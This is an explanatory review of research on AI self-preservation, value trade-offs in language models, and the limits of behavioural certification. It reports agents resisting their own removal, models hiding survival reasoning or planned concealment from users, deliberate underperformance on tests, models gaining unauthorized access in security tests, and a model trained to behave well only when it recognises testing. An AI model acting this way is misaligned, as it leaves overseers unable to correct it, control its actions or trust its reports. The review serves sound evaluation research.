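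Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same scenarios to test whether reinforcement learning makes such answers more common. The method they studied rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, at 16 points in its training, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o flagged 25 percent of responses before the model had any training on preferences or rewards. The figure rose to 46.1 percent at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 percent in the finished model. A larger version of the model started at 35.5 percent and ended at 22.4 percent.

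To check the scoring, Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same responses. The two judges agreed 68.75 percent of the time on average, 55.3 percent at the peak and 88.2 percent for the finished model. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but it may be little better than chance.

| Point in training | GPT-4o flagged | The two judges agreed on | A judge that never flagged anything would agree on |
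|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 of 76 | 57 | 57 |
| Step 200 | 35 of 76 | 42 | 41 |
| Finished model | 9 of 76 | 67 | 67 |

The average gap between the two judges' scores supports the same conclusion. At the start and end of training, it equals GPT-4o's own average score, as it would if Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored nearly everything at zero. In that case, agreement rises late in training just because GPT-4o flags fewer responses. The researchers suggest that the final responses were easier to classify, but the figures can be explained without that. The rise and fall may still be real, since GPT-4o used the same standard for instrumental behavior throughout, but the result depends on that standard, and Gemini apparently used a different one. For the overall decline, the paper reports p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 in its abstract and 0.009 and 0.02 in its text, all below the usual threshold of 0.05.

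Judges can agree much more closely when they have a detailed definition and a record of actions. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models judged 6,944 conversations between tool-using agents and a simulated human. The judges agreed in 96.1 percent of cases on whether the agent had shown self-preservation. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The main judge's kappa with human labels was 0.77.

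### One act, several causes

Even when judges agree about what an agent did, they may not know why. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that deletes important material. The model may have been working against its users, or it may have misunderstood them or received conflicting instructions. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a concerning act isn't enough to show misalignment, and offers a method that starts by generating rival explanations.

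A misread instruction can look like self-preservation. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, examined a test in which a model reads that if it scores above 50 percent on some arithmetic, its developers will not deploy it and will make it unlearn what it knows. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100 percent, but it scored 50 or below in 60.5 percent of runs. The instructions also said that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1's reasoning often treated this as a request for a low score. After Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and made the consequences less prominent in the documentation, the rate fell to 4.2 percent, about what R1's ordinary errors would produce. For o3, it fell from 31.6 percent to zero. Making the consequences less prominent could also have weakened a real motive, so the misunderstanding may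 not explain the whole drop.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate motives by changing who would lose out from a decision. They tested 15 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in 142 scenarios where a simulated human leaves the agent to make a decision about itself. For example, an agent at a hospital pharmacy has to report its own faulty dose checks, knowing the report will lead to its removal. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of conversations, with rates ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was highest, at 69 percent, when the agent had to decide whether to give up access or computing power. In four pairs of scenarios, the researchers kept the decision the same and changed what was at stake.

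| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
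| Decide what survives a cost cut | An ordinary tool would go: 64% | The agent would go: 51% |

The first two pairs are among the better evidence that some current agents act to protect themselves. The knowledge test is close to the one that confused R1, though, so part of that difference could come from agents that misunderstood what the user wanted. In the third pair, the agents seem to have been protecting the clinic. The last pair is a warning to anyone who tests for self-preservation without a comparison. An observer who saw only the second version would conclude that half of the agents tried to save themselves, but agents were at least as willing to save an ordinary tool. (The difference between 64 and 51 percent is not statistically significant.)

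Less severe consequences reduced some kinds of self-preservation but not others. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, self-preservation in which it mentioned its own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent of conversations, while self-preservation in which it mentioned the task stayed at 12 percent. An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but here they predicted how its behavior would change, which is some evidence that they were real.

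For three of the models, the researchers could also read the reasoning behind the replies. That reasoning differed between models, even in conversations that judges had scored the same way, as self-preservation. gpt-oss-120b reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 such conversations, and told the human so in only 17 of those 35. Kimi K3 reasoned mostly about the people who depended on it. Qwen3.8-27B kept returning to the goal in its instructions and often planned to hide what it was doing, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues think looks more like playing an assigned role.

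Models may also have learned such behavior from human writing, without any purpose of their own. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models protected other models from shutdown. One suggestion was that they were reproducing a human instinct to save others, learned from human data. Such a habit would be hard to distinguish from a drive in any one scenario, but it should persist in situations where it serves no purpose.

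### The same model in different tests

If these tests measure stable tendencies, a model that scores high on one should also score high on others. This was largely true within *SurvAIval*, where the models ranked in a similar order on two separate sets of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which allows a rough comparison across studies, had the highest rate of self-preservation in *SurvAIval* and the second-highest rate of shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, however, it disobeyed at most 1.1 percent of genuine shutdown requests when it could check their source, and it was the model most easily stopped by false ones.

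These results are compatible if the tendency is narrower than a drive to keep running. The simulated human in *SurvAIval* leaves the decision to the agent and then says nothing more, while a shutdown request is a direct order. Gemini 3.1 Pro may obey orders to stop but still favor carrying on when nobody tells it what to do. Someone who saw only one of these logs would have drawn a confident conclusion about its drive for self-preservation and wrongly predicted its behavior in the other test.

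## What tests of value trade-offs in language models have found

Tests for self-preservation mostly record whether an agent took a particular action, but measuring a trade-off weight takes many choices between things the agent might care about. Language models are convenient to study because they can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. Some researchers ask a model for its stated preferences, while others infer its revealed preferences from what it chooses in a given situation. Researchers define these terms differently, and some count a choice in an imaginary dilemma as revealed. If a weight reflects the model rather than the test, different methods should give roughly the same answer.

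### Choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that coherent value systems have already emerged in language models. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then fitted a utility model that gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers:

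P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so this works much like the logistic choice model. If two outcomes differ by 1 point and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model picks the better one 84 percent of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce cycles 25 percent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 percent of the time.

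The answers are clearly not arbitrary, but any consistent rule would pass the test for cycles. For example, a model that always picked the description that came first alphabetically would pass it perfectly.

To find trade-off weights, Mazeika and colleagues varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved in a country, and fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the slope *a* is 1 for both countries, *b* must be about 2.3 points higher for Japan, and the ten-to-one rate holds for any number of lives. If *a* were 1.2 for American lives and the other values stayed the same, the rate would be about 7 to 1 for one Japanese life and 3 to 1 for a hundred. A single rate therefore describes the trade-off only if the two curves have the same slope. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny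 favoring one country's people if asked directly.

Other evidence suggests that models' trade-offs are less orderly than their rankings. MINT Research compared a ladder of increasingly good outcomes with one fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose the ladder option at least as often at each higher step. When the choice was between increasing levels of human happiness and saving one alligator, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's rate of choosing happiness fell twice as the level rose. On average, models' rankings rose steadily only 59.5 percent of the time, though turning on reasoning generally helped. Some of these drops may be noise. With 20 answers per step, as in the alligator example, a model with a 50 percent chance of choosing the ladder option at two neighboring steps would choose it less often at the higher one in 44 percent of experiments.

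### What models say and what they choose

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared what models say about their values with what they choose in dilemmas. Their test, LitmusValues, covers 16 values from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles, such as privacy, truthfulness and care. To measure stated preferences, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold.

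The test of revealed preferences used 3,000 dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also listed the values supporting each action. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has been manipulating its test results, but shutting it down would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. When a model chooses an action, the values supporting that action count as winning against the values supporting the other. These wins are used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

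The correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction before one can confidently distinguish it from zero. The result is therefore good evidence that the rankings don't agree, but not that they are opposed. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and 1st in their choices. That difference alone takes about 0.25 off the correlation, which for 16 ranks is

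1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4,080

The value rankings revealed by models' choices were steadier than the rankings the models stated. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 for its choices and 0.55 for its statements, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.63. The comparison isn't exact, because Chiu and colleagues checked the choices across five settings, such as healthcare and education, but checked the statements across five wordings. In other models, the revealed rankings changed little with more reasoning and usually changed little with model size.

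The rankings changed with who was affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems, while truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. Each action can also support several values, so it is hard to tell which one led a model to choose it. If a model always followed the rules, every value that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had attached to following them would be credited with wins.

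In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing models to choose distorts these comparisons. They repeated the test on 24 models, sometimes letting them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and left those neutral answers out of the rankings. When models could be neutral on the direct questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation between the two sets of answers rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. This is some of the best evidence that models' stated values are related to their choices, at least where the model has a definite view.

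When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This is weaker evidence against stable values than it sounds, because few definite choices remained. A model that is neutral in 95 percent of the 3,000 dilemmas makes only 150 definite choices, or about 19 for each value if every action supports just one value.

Models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 percent of the direct questions, which may be more revealing than the correlations. A model that answers "Depends" may have views that vary with the details of a case. If so, no single ranking of values will describe it. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the two rankings closer, and for Claude models it consistently moved them further apart.

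### Choosing a task and then doing it

Gu, Wang and Han (2025) ran an earlier comparison in *Alignment Revisited*, using 23 general questions, each followed by specific cases. The chance that a model would follow a given principle differed between the general question and the cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of the differences between a model's general answers and its specific choices are not inconsistencies. One general question was whether people prioritize looks over money when choosing a partner. The model then had to answer as "Peter", choosing between a very attractive woman and one with a higher income. It could believe that most people prioritize looks and still pick the higher income. Another general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the specific cases, a self-driving car could save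 five pedestrians by hitting one person in one case and two in another. A model that swerves into one person but not two may be applying the same weight both times. Nottingham, in *Lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, also objects to giving the model a human identity and to treating its choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that a model answering a hypothetical question faces no consequences and so reveals nothing. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the chosen one. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. In others, models chose between two questions to answer, or between two professional assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work.

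For the same amount of output, the models generally chose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The gap between a model's favorite and least favorite types of question was typically more than 600 Elo points, enough for the favorite to be chosen 97 percent of the time. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Such a question rated 310 points lower than an otherwise similar question at the baseline level, so it would be chosen over that question only about 14 percent of the time. Nearly every model's favorites were questions that the researchers had created by working backward from what models write when they can write anything.

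These results are good evidence of stable tendencies, but it is harder to tell what the models value. An observer can be confident that a model will avoid a question with an unwelcome answer without knowing whether it is sparing the asker's feelings or repeating a habit that earned high ratings in training. It is also unclear how a bad choice affects a model. A person who picks the longer job has to sit through it, but nobody knows whether converting 40 temperatures is any worse for a model than converting 20. Wang and colleagues use output length as a stand-in for effort and acknowledge that it may miss what matters.

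Models may also choose an option because of where it appears in the question. Researchers often handle this by asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did. The Center for AI Safety does the same in its rankings of newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Averaging stops the bias from favoring either outcome, but it makes preferences look weaker than they are.

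| How often the model picks the first of two equally good options | Picks the preferred outcome when it comes first | When it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 76% | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 97% | 99% | 9% | 54% |

Two equally good outcomes are still each chosen 50 percent of the time on average, so position bias of this simple kind doesn't move the point of indifference. But an average of 54 percent could mean a weak preference, or a fairly strong one masked by a strong bias. Wang and colleagues estimated the bias separately and found that it was large in several models. When they dropped every model that would pick one position at least 76 percent of the time between equal options, 14 models remained for the questions and 13 for the work assignments. Among the 13, more capable models no longer had clearly fewer cycles. Position bias in weaker models may therefore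 explain part of the apparent link between capability and coherence.

### Weighing errors and feelings

Researchers can measure trade-off weights more directly in medical decisions, because these require balancing missed illnesses against false alarms. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models patient information from four areas, including heart disease and infant crying. The model could diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. To account for the model's beliefs, they asked it in a separate conversation how likely the illness was.

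Suppose a model loses 1 point for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness, and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 4p for ruling it out. The model should rule out the illness when *p* is below 12.5 percent, diagnose it when *p* is above 50 percent, and defer in between. An observer can use those two switching points to calculate the relative weights the model gives to the three outcomes.

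The researchers fitted such weights to each model's decisions and also asked each model to state its weights. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched what the weights implied.

| Model | Weights the model reported | Weights fitted to its decisions | Weights fitted again, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
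| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted weights had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. The models' own reports were still poor guides, and often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Some models also deferred nearly every time, which shows that they treated deferring as having little downside but is weak evidence of how they weighed the two kinds of error.

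The last column gives more reason to doubt that the weights are fixed. Adding the model's own probability estimate to the prompt made its choices more consistent, but it also changed the weights substantially. The models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a change in the models' effective preferences, but the original decisions may instead have rested on a different estimate of the risk. The researchers found that random errors in the stated probabilities hardly affected the weights, but that doesn't rule out a systematic difference between the two estimates. Either way, weights measured with one prompt would not accurately predict the same model's decisions with the other.

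When the researchers told a model how heavily to weigh each error, its fitted weights usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and they sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied the conflict between honesty and kindness. In one of their scenarios, a speaker who thinks a cake deserves one star out of five has to tell the baker something. The model picks from eight phrases, four descriptions and their negations. The researchers then fit a formula that psychologists developed for polite speech in people:

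utility of a phrase = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation

Information is how well a listener could work out the true rating from the phrase. Kindness is how good a rating the phrase suggests. Self-presentation is how well the phrase shows that the speaker is aiming for a particular balance between the two. Someone who calls a terrible cake "not amazing" gives up some information to be kind, and also shows the baker that they are trying to be kind.

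The fitted weights varied as one would expect. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. Instructions to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted the weights toward those goals, and by more than the same goals shift people's weights. The fitted weights also predicted unseen answers with about half the average squared error of randomly chosen weights, although random weights are easy to beat.

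Murthy and colleagues also tracked eight combinations of open model, training data and training method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The final weights seemed to depend more on the original model than on the feedback data or the method. This suggests that a model has a default balance between honesty and kindness, and that a sentence in the prompt can easily override it.

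### Requests that set two values against each other

In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Andy Liu and colleagues tested models on generated conflicts between values. Models gave less weight to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as user autonomy, in open-ended conversations than in multiple-choice questions. Putting a detailed ranking of values in the instructions brought models 14 percent closer to that ranking. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the improvement was about 23 percent for a set of three values but only 4 percent for six.

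In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 40,000 requests that each set two values against each other. An automatic grader scored how strongly a reply expressed each value. The researchers report that models trained on the same written principles often responded differently, and that strong disagreement tended to expose contradictions or gaps in the principles. When two models weigh values differently, the reason may therefore be only that their principles don't settle the conflict.

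Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, used these requests to rank 3,302 values for each model, then tested whether the rankings predicted replies that had not been used to produce them. Some models' values were evidently much easier to infer than others', with accuracy ranging from 62.4 percent for o4-mini to 88.1 percent for Grok-4, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

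The researchers then tested the four models with some of the clearest rankings in longer conversations, which another AI system conducted and graded. The original rankings predicted better than chance which value would prevail, especially when the two values were far apart. But the test covered only 20 pairs, and they had chosen pairs with large differences.

The rankings mostly failed to predict refusals. Hua and colleagues rewrote borderline requests to include values that a model ranked highly, but overall this made the models no more likely to comply. Training may have given the models something like fixed rules about refusals, which no ordinary value outweighs. But the rewritten requests were not always a fair test. In one, a user asks for reasons why women drive badly and mentions having just done well on a calculus exam, to appeal to Grok-4's regard for academic excellence. Answering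 would not promote academic excellence, so a model that cared about it would have no more reason to comply.

### From preferences to behavior

Measured preferences predict behavior best when the behavior resembles the measurement. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models about 72 possible recipients of donations. Rankings from pairwise choices matched the models' direct rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The pairwise rankings also predicted which recipient a model would advise a user to support, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These correlations are strong, but asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation.

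Refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when asked for donation advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user could easily mistake one of these refusals for a neutral policy.

The effect nearly vanished when models had to complete tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a certain recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9 to 89.5 percent. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

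Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a larger test on seven models. They first ranked each model's preferences among religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices the researchers had not used to fit them. Each model then wrote pairs of essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each pair, a win for one text would fund an outcome high in the model's ranking, and a win for the other would fund an outcome low in it. Three AI judges compared the texts without knowing which outcome each would fund.

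| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the text named first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and its margin of error, from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, allows only a small effect. The models could clearly write better when urged to, and the judges could tell the difference. The models probably did not ignore the consequences either, because they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed the outright refusals.

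One explanation is that the rankings describe little more than how models answer questions about preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest another, that training models to be helpful pushes them to work well for everyone. The models could still have preferences, just as a nurse can have favorite patients and treat them all equally well. If helpfulness is suppressing those preferences, they might reappear in situations where it has less influence.

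In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted at a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive the money. A model's persistence may show a preference that the quality of its work doesn't, because the model has to decide when to stop, and the instructions may leave that decision open.

Games provide another test, because the model's choices affect its own score. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models without special instructions seemed more concerned about others and the environment in preference questions than in strategic games. In the games, they favored their own payoff more than their answers had predicted. But their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another. Models may weigh their own payoff against other concerns fairly consistently within one kind of situation, even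 if an observer can't use a questionnaire to predict how they will do so in games.

### Drives and weights in the same models

Mazeika and colleagues measured something like drives in the models whose exchange rates they studied. They rated how much power each outcome would give an AI, then correlated those ratings with the models' utilities. Models of all sizes moderately favored non-coercive power. Larger models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. They were also less favorable to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, which resembles the goal protection on Omohundro's list.

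The models also seemed to distinguish means from ends. In 20 small scenarios, a starting situation could lead to a good or a bad ending with given probabilities. As models got larger, their utilities for the starting situations more closely matched those calculated from the endings. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so the models were apparently using what they knew about how one situation leads to another.

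These results don't show that drives are easier to read than weights. Both were measured by asking which outcome a model would prefer, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. A score for power also averages over many outcomes, while an exchange rate depends on the curves for two particular goods, so errors in individual answers would affect the exchange rate more, even if the model's views about both were equally definite.

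LitmusValues connects values to drives by including some dilemmas in which an action amounts to seeking power or preserving the AI system itself. Chiu and colleagues calculated how much more common such risky behavior was when an action supported a particular value. Many values predicted it, including some that sound harmless, such as care. This result is partly circular, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the same actions with both the values and the risks. Better evidence comes from HarmBench, a separate test of harmful requests, where the values also predicted behavior.

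Neither study tests the hypothesis directly, because neither has observers judge drives and weights from the same record. Drives can also look different when the method changes. Hua and colleagues ranked values by what models expressed in chat replies, and "self-preservation" came out relatively high for Claude models. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, even to keep its own machine running. The comparison is loose because the models were not the same, but an observer who had only the chat rankings would probably have predicted a different result.

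## What behavior alone can certify about an AI system's values

Suppose a potential customer asks the company from the earlier examples for a certificate that its assistant won't take computing power without permission. An evaluator who can only watch what the assistant does could sign any of four statements, which need very different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant committed no violation in these tests | A complete record and a reliable way to recognize violations |
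| Violations are rarer than a given rate in situations like these | A random sample of those situations, and an assistant that behaves the same in tests as in use |
| The assistant has no drive to acquire computing power | Tests that an assistant with such a drive would probably fail |
| The assistant's values are acceptable everywhere | A reason to think its behavior in tests carries over to situations nobody has tried |

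The customer probably cares most about the last statement, which also assumes that the assistant has settled values to certify. That assumption is doubtful for language models whose value rankings change depending on how they are asked.

Even a modest claim about what an AI system has done can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's records for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some transcripts with internet access, and those contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no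 others as serious.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the evaluator runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no violation. If the assistant commits a violation with probability *p* in each test, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, and smaller for any higher rate. The evaluator can therefore give 0.1 percent as the 95 percent upper limit on *p*. For *n* clean tests, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

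| Clean tests | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate could be zero in every row. But 3,000 clean tests can't distinguish an assistant that would never take another team's quota from one that would take it a million times in a billion jobs. One violation in those tests would raise the limit only to about 0.16 percent.

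Some AI systems get clean test records by luck. If a developer tests 20 versions of an assistant and each has a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, about one of them will pass all 3,000 tests. A developer who keeps retraining until a version passes and reports only that version's results will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the scenario determines whether the assistant commits a violation, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. Even with 3,000 independent tests, the limit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent if the scoring program misses half of all violations.

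### When use differs from the test

The limit was calculated correctly, but it applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose the assistant takes another team's quota whenever a deadline is close and the administrator is away. If no test combines those conditions, the assistant will pass every test. If 2 percent of real jobs combine them, it will commit 20 million violations in a billion jobs, which is 20 times what the certificate seemed to allow.

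Anthropic's search shows how much the measured rate of incidents depends on the choice of situations. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. The original search covered transcripts where Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents in 141,000, or one in 47,000. The rate was far higher in a hacking exercise run by the AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. These figures come from different models and setups, so they aren't estimates of a single rate, and quoting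 one without describing the situations would be badly misleading.

A model can also behave well in one kind of test and not in another. Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut in its 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, which puts the upper limit on its rate of doing so at 1.8 percent if the runs were independent. The fourth incident in Anthropic's records involved an early version of the same model. These results are compatible because an office task with written rules is quite unlike a hacking exercise that the model has been told is simulated.

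The incidents made Anthropic less confident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

### Certifying that a drive is absent

Passing a set of tests is evidence against a drive only to the extent that an assistant with the drive would have failed them. An evaluator can estimate how often it would fail by training a copy of the assistant to hoard computing power and giving it the same tests. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the original hoards, and that an assistant without the drive always passes. A pass lowers that estimate to 2.4 percent if the tests catch the trained hoarder 90 percent of the time, but only to 18.4 percent if they catch it 10 percent of the time. This method may overstate how well the tests work, because a model trained to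 hoard could do so more crudely than one that picked up the habit by accident.

No behavioral test can show that a drive is absent. An assistant might have a slight liking for computing power that its rules outweighed in every test. The evaluator can certify only that any drive was too weak to affect behavior under the tested conditions, but that may be all the customer needs.

Certifying that an agent lacks a named drive is still easier than certifying that its values are acceptable. If the drive is hoarding, the evaluator knows what behavior to look for, and can design a test and try it on an agent built to hoard. An agent's values could be unacceptable in an unlimited number of ways, most of which nobody has thought to test for.

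### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, presents a theorem about what passing tests can establish. It uses these definitions:

- An evaluation regime is a finite test procedure. It can produce only a finite set of histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses.
- An alignment hypothesis is an account of how the system would act in every possible history, perhaps because of a reward function or a set of rules.
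- An evaluation signal is anything the system can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the style of a prompt. A system is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on such a signal.
- A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything the evaluator might observe.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the evaluator sees behavior in only a finite set of histories. Second, under some of the possible hypotheses, the system's behavior depends on the evaluation signal. Third, two of the possible hypotheses agree about everything the system does in the tested histories but disagree about what it does elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can determine from behavior alone which of those two hypotheses is true.

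In the proof, the probability of each history depends on how likely the evaluator is to give each input and how likely the system is to give each response, averaged over the signals the system might receive. Since the two hypotheses predict the same responses throughout the test, each history has the same probability under both.

The final assumption already contains nearly all of this result, since a test can't distinguish two hypotheses that agree about everything that happens in it. The proof doesn't need the assumption about evaluation signals. It would work equally well with an assistant that ignored such signals but mishandled one request that nobody had tested. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs of hypotheses follow directly from testing being finite, and says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

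The theorem also doesn't account for how plausible the rival hypotheses are. A driving test can't establish how someone will behave on every road, but examiners still have good reason to trust some drivers more than others. An evaluator can also certify a system's values without identifying a single hypothesis, as long as every hypothesis that fits the evidence is acceptable. Similarly, ambiguity about a reward function is harmless when every candidate gives the same answer to the user's question.

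Evaluation awareness matters more for the sampling bound than for the theorem. Without it, an evaluator can choose tests at random from the jobs an assistant will actually do, and the bound holds no matter how many jobs remain untested. If the assistant can recognize tests, choosing at random is no longer enough, because every test differs from real use in at least one way.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. All three would pass the tests, and the sampling bound would put their failure rate below 0.3 percent, yet the third would take the shortcut in about half of the layouts in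 use. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave well only when the prompt made it obvious that it was being tested. The experiment shows that such systems are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

A second result in the paper is more useful to an evaluator. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any behavior in tests and its probability in use. Then

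V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

where I(Z; R) measures how much the system's observations, Z, reveal about R, which is whether it is in a test or in use. If the observations reveal nothing, both sides are zero and the system must behave the same way in both.

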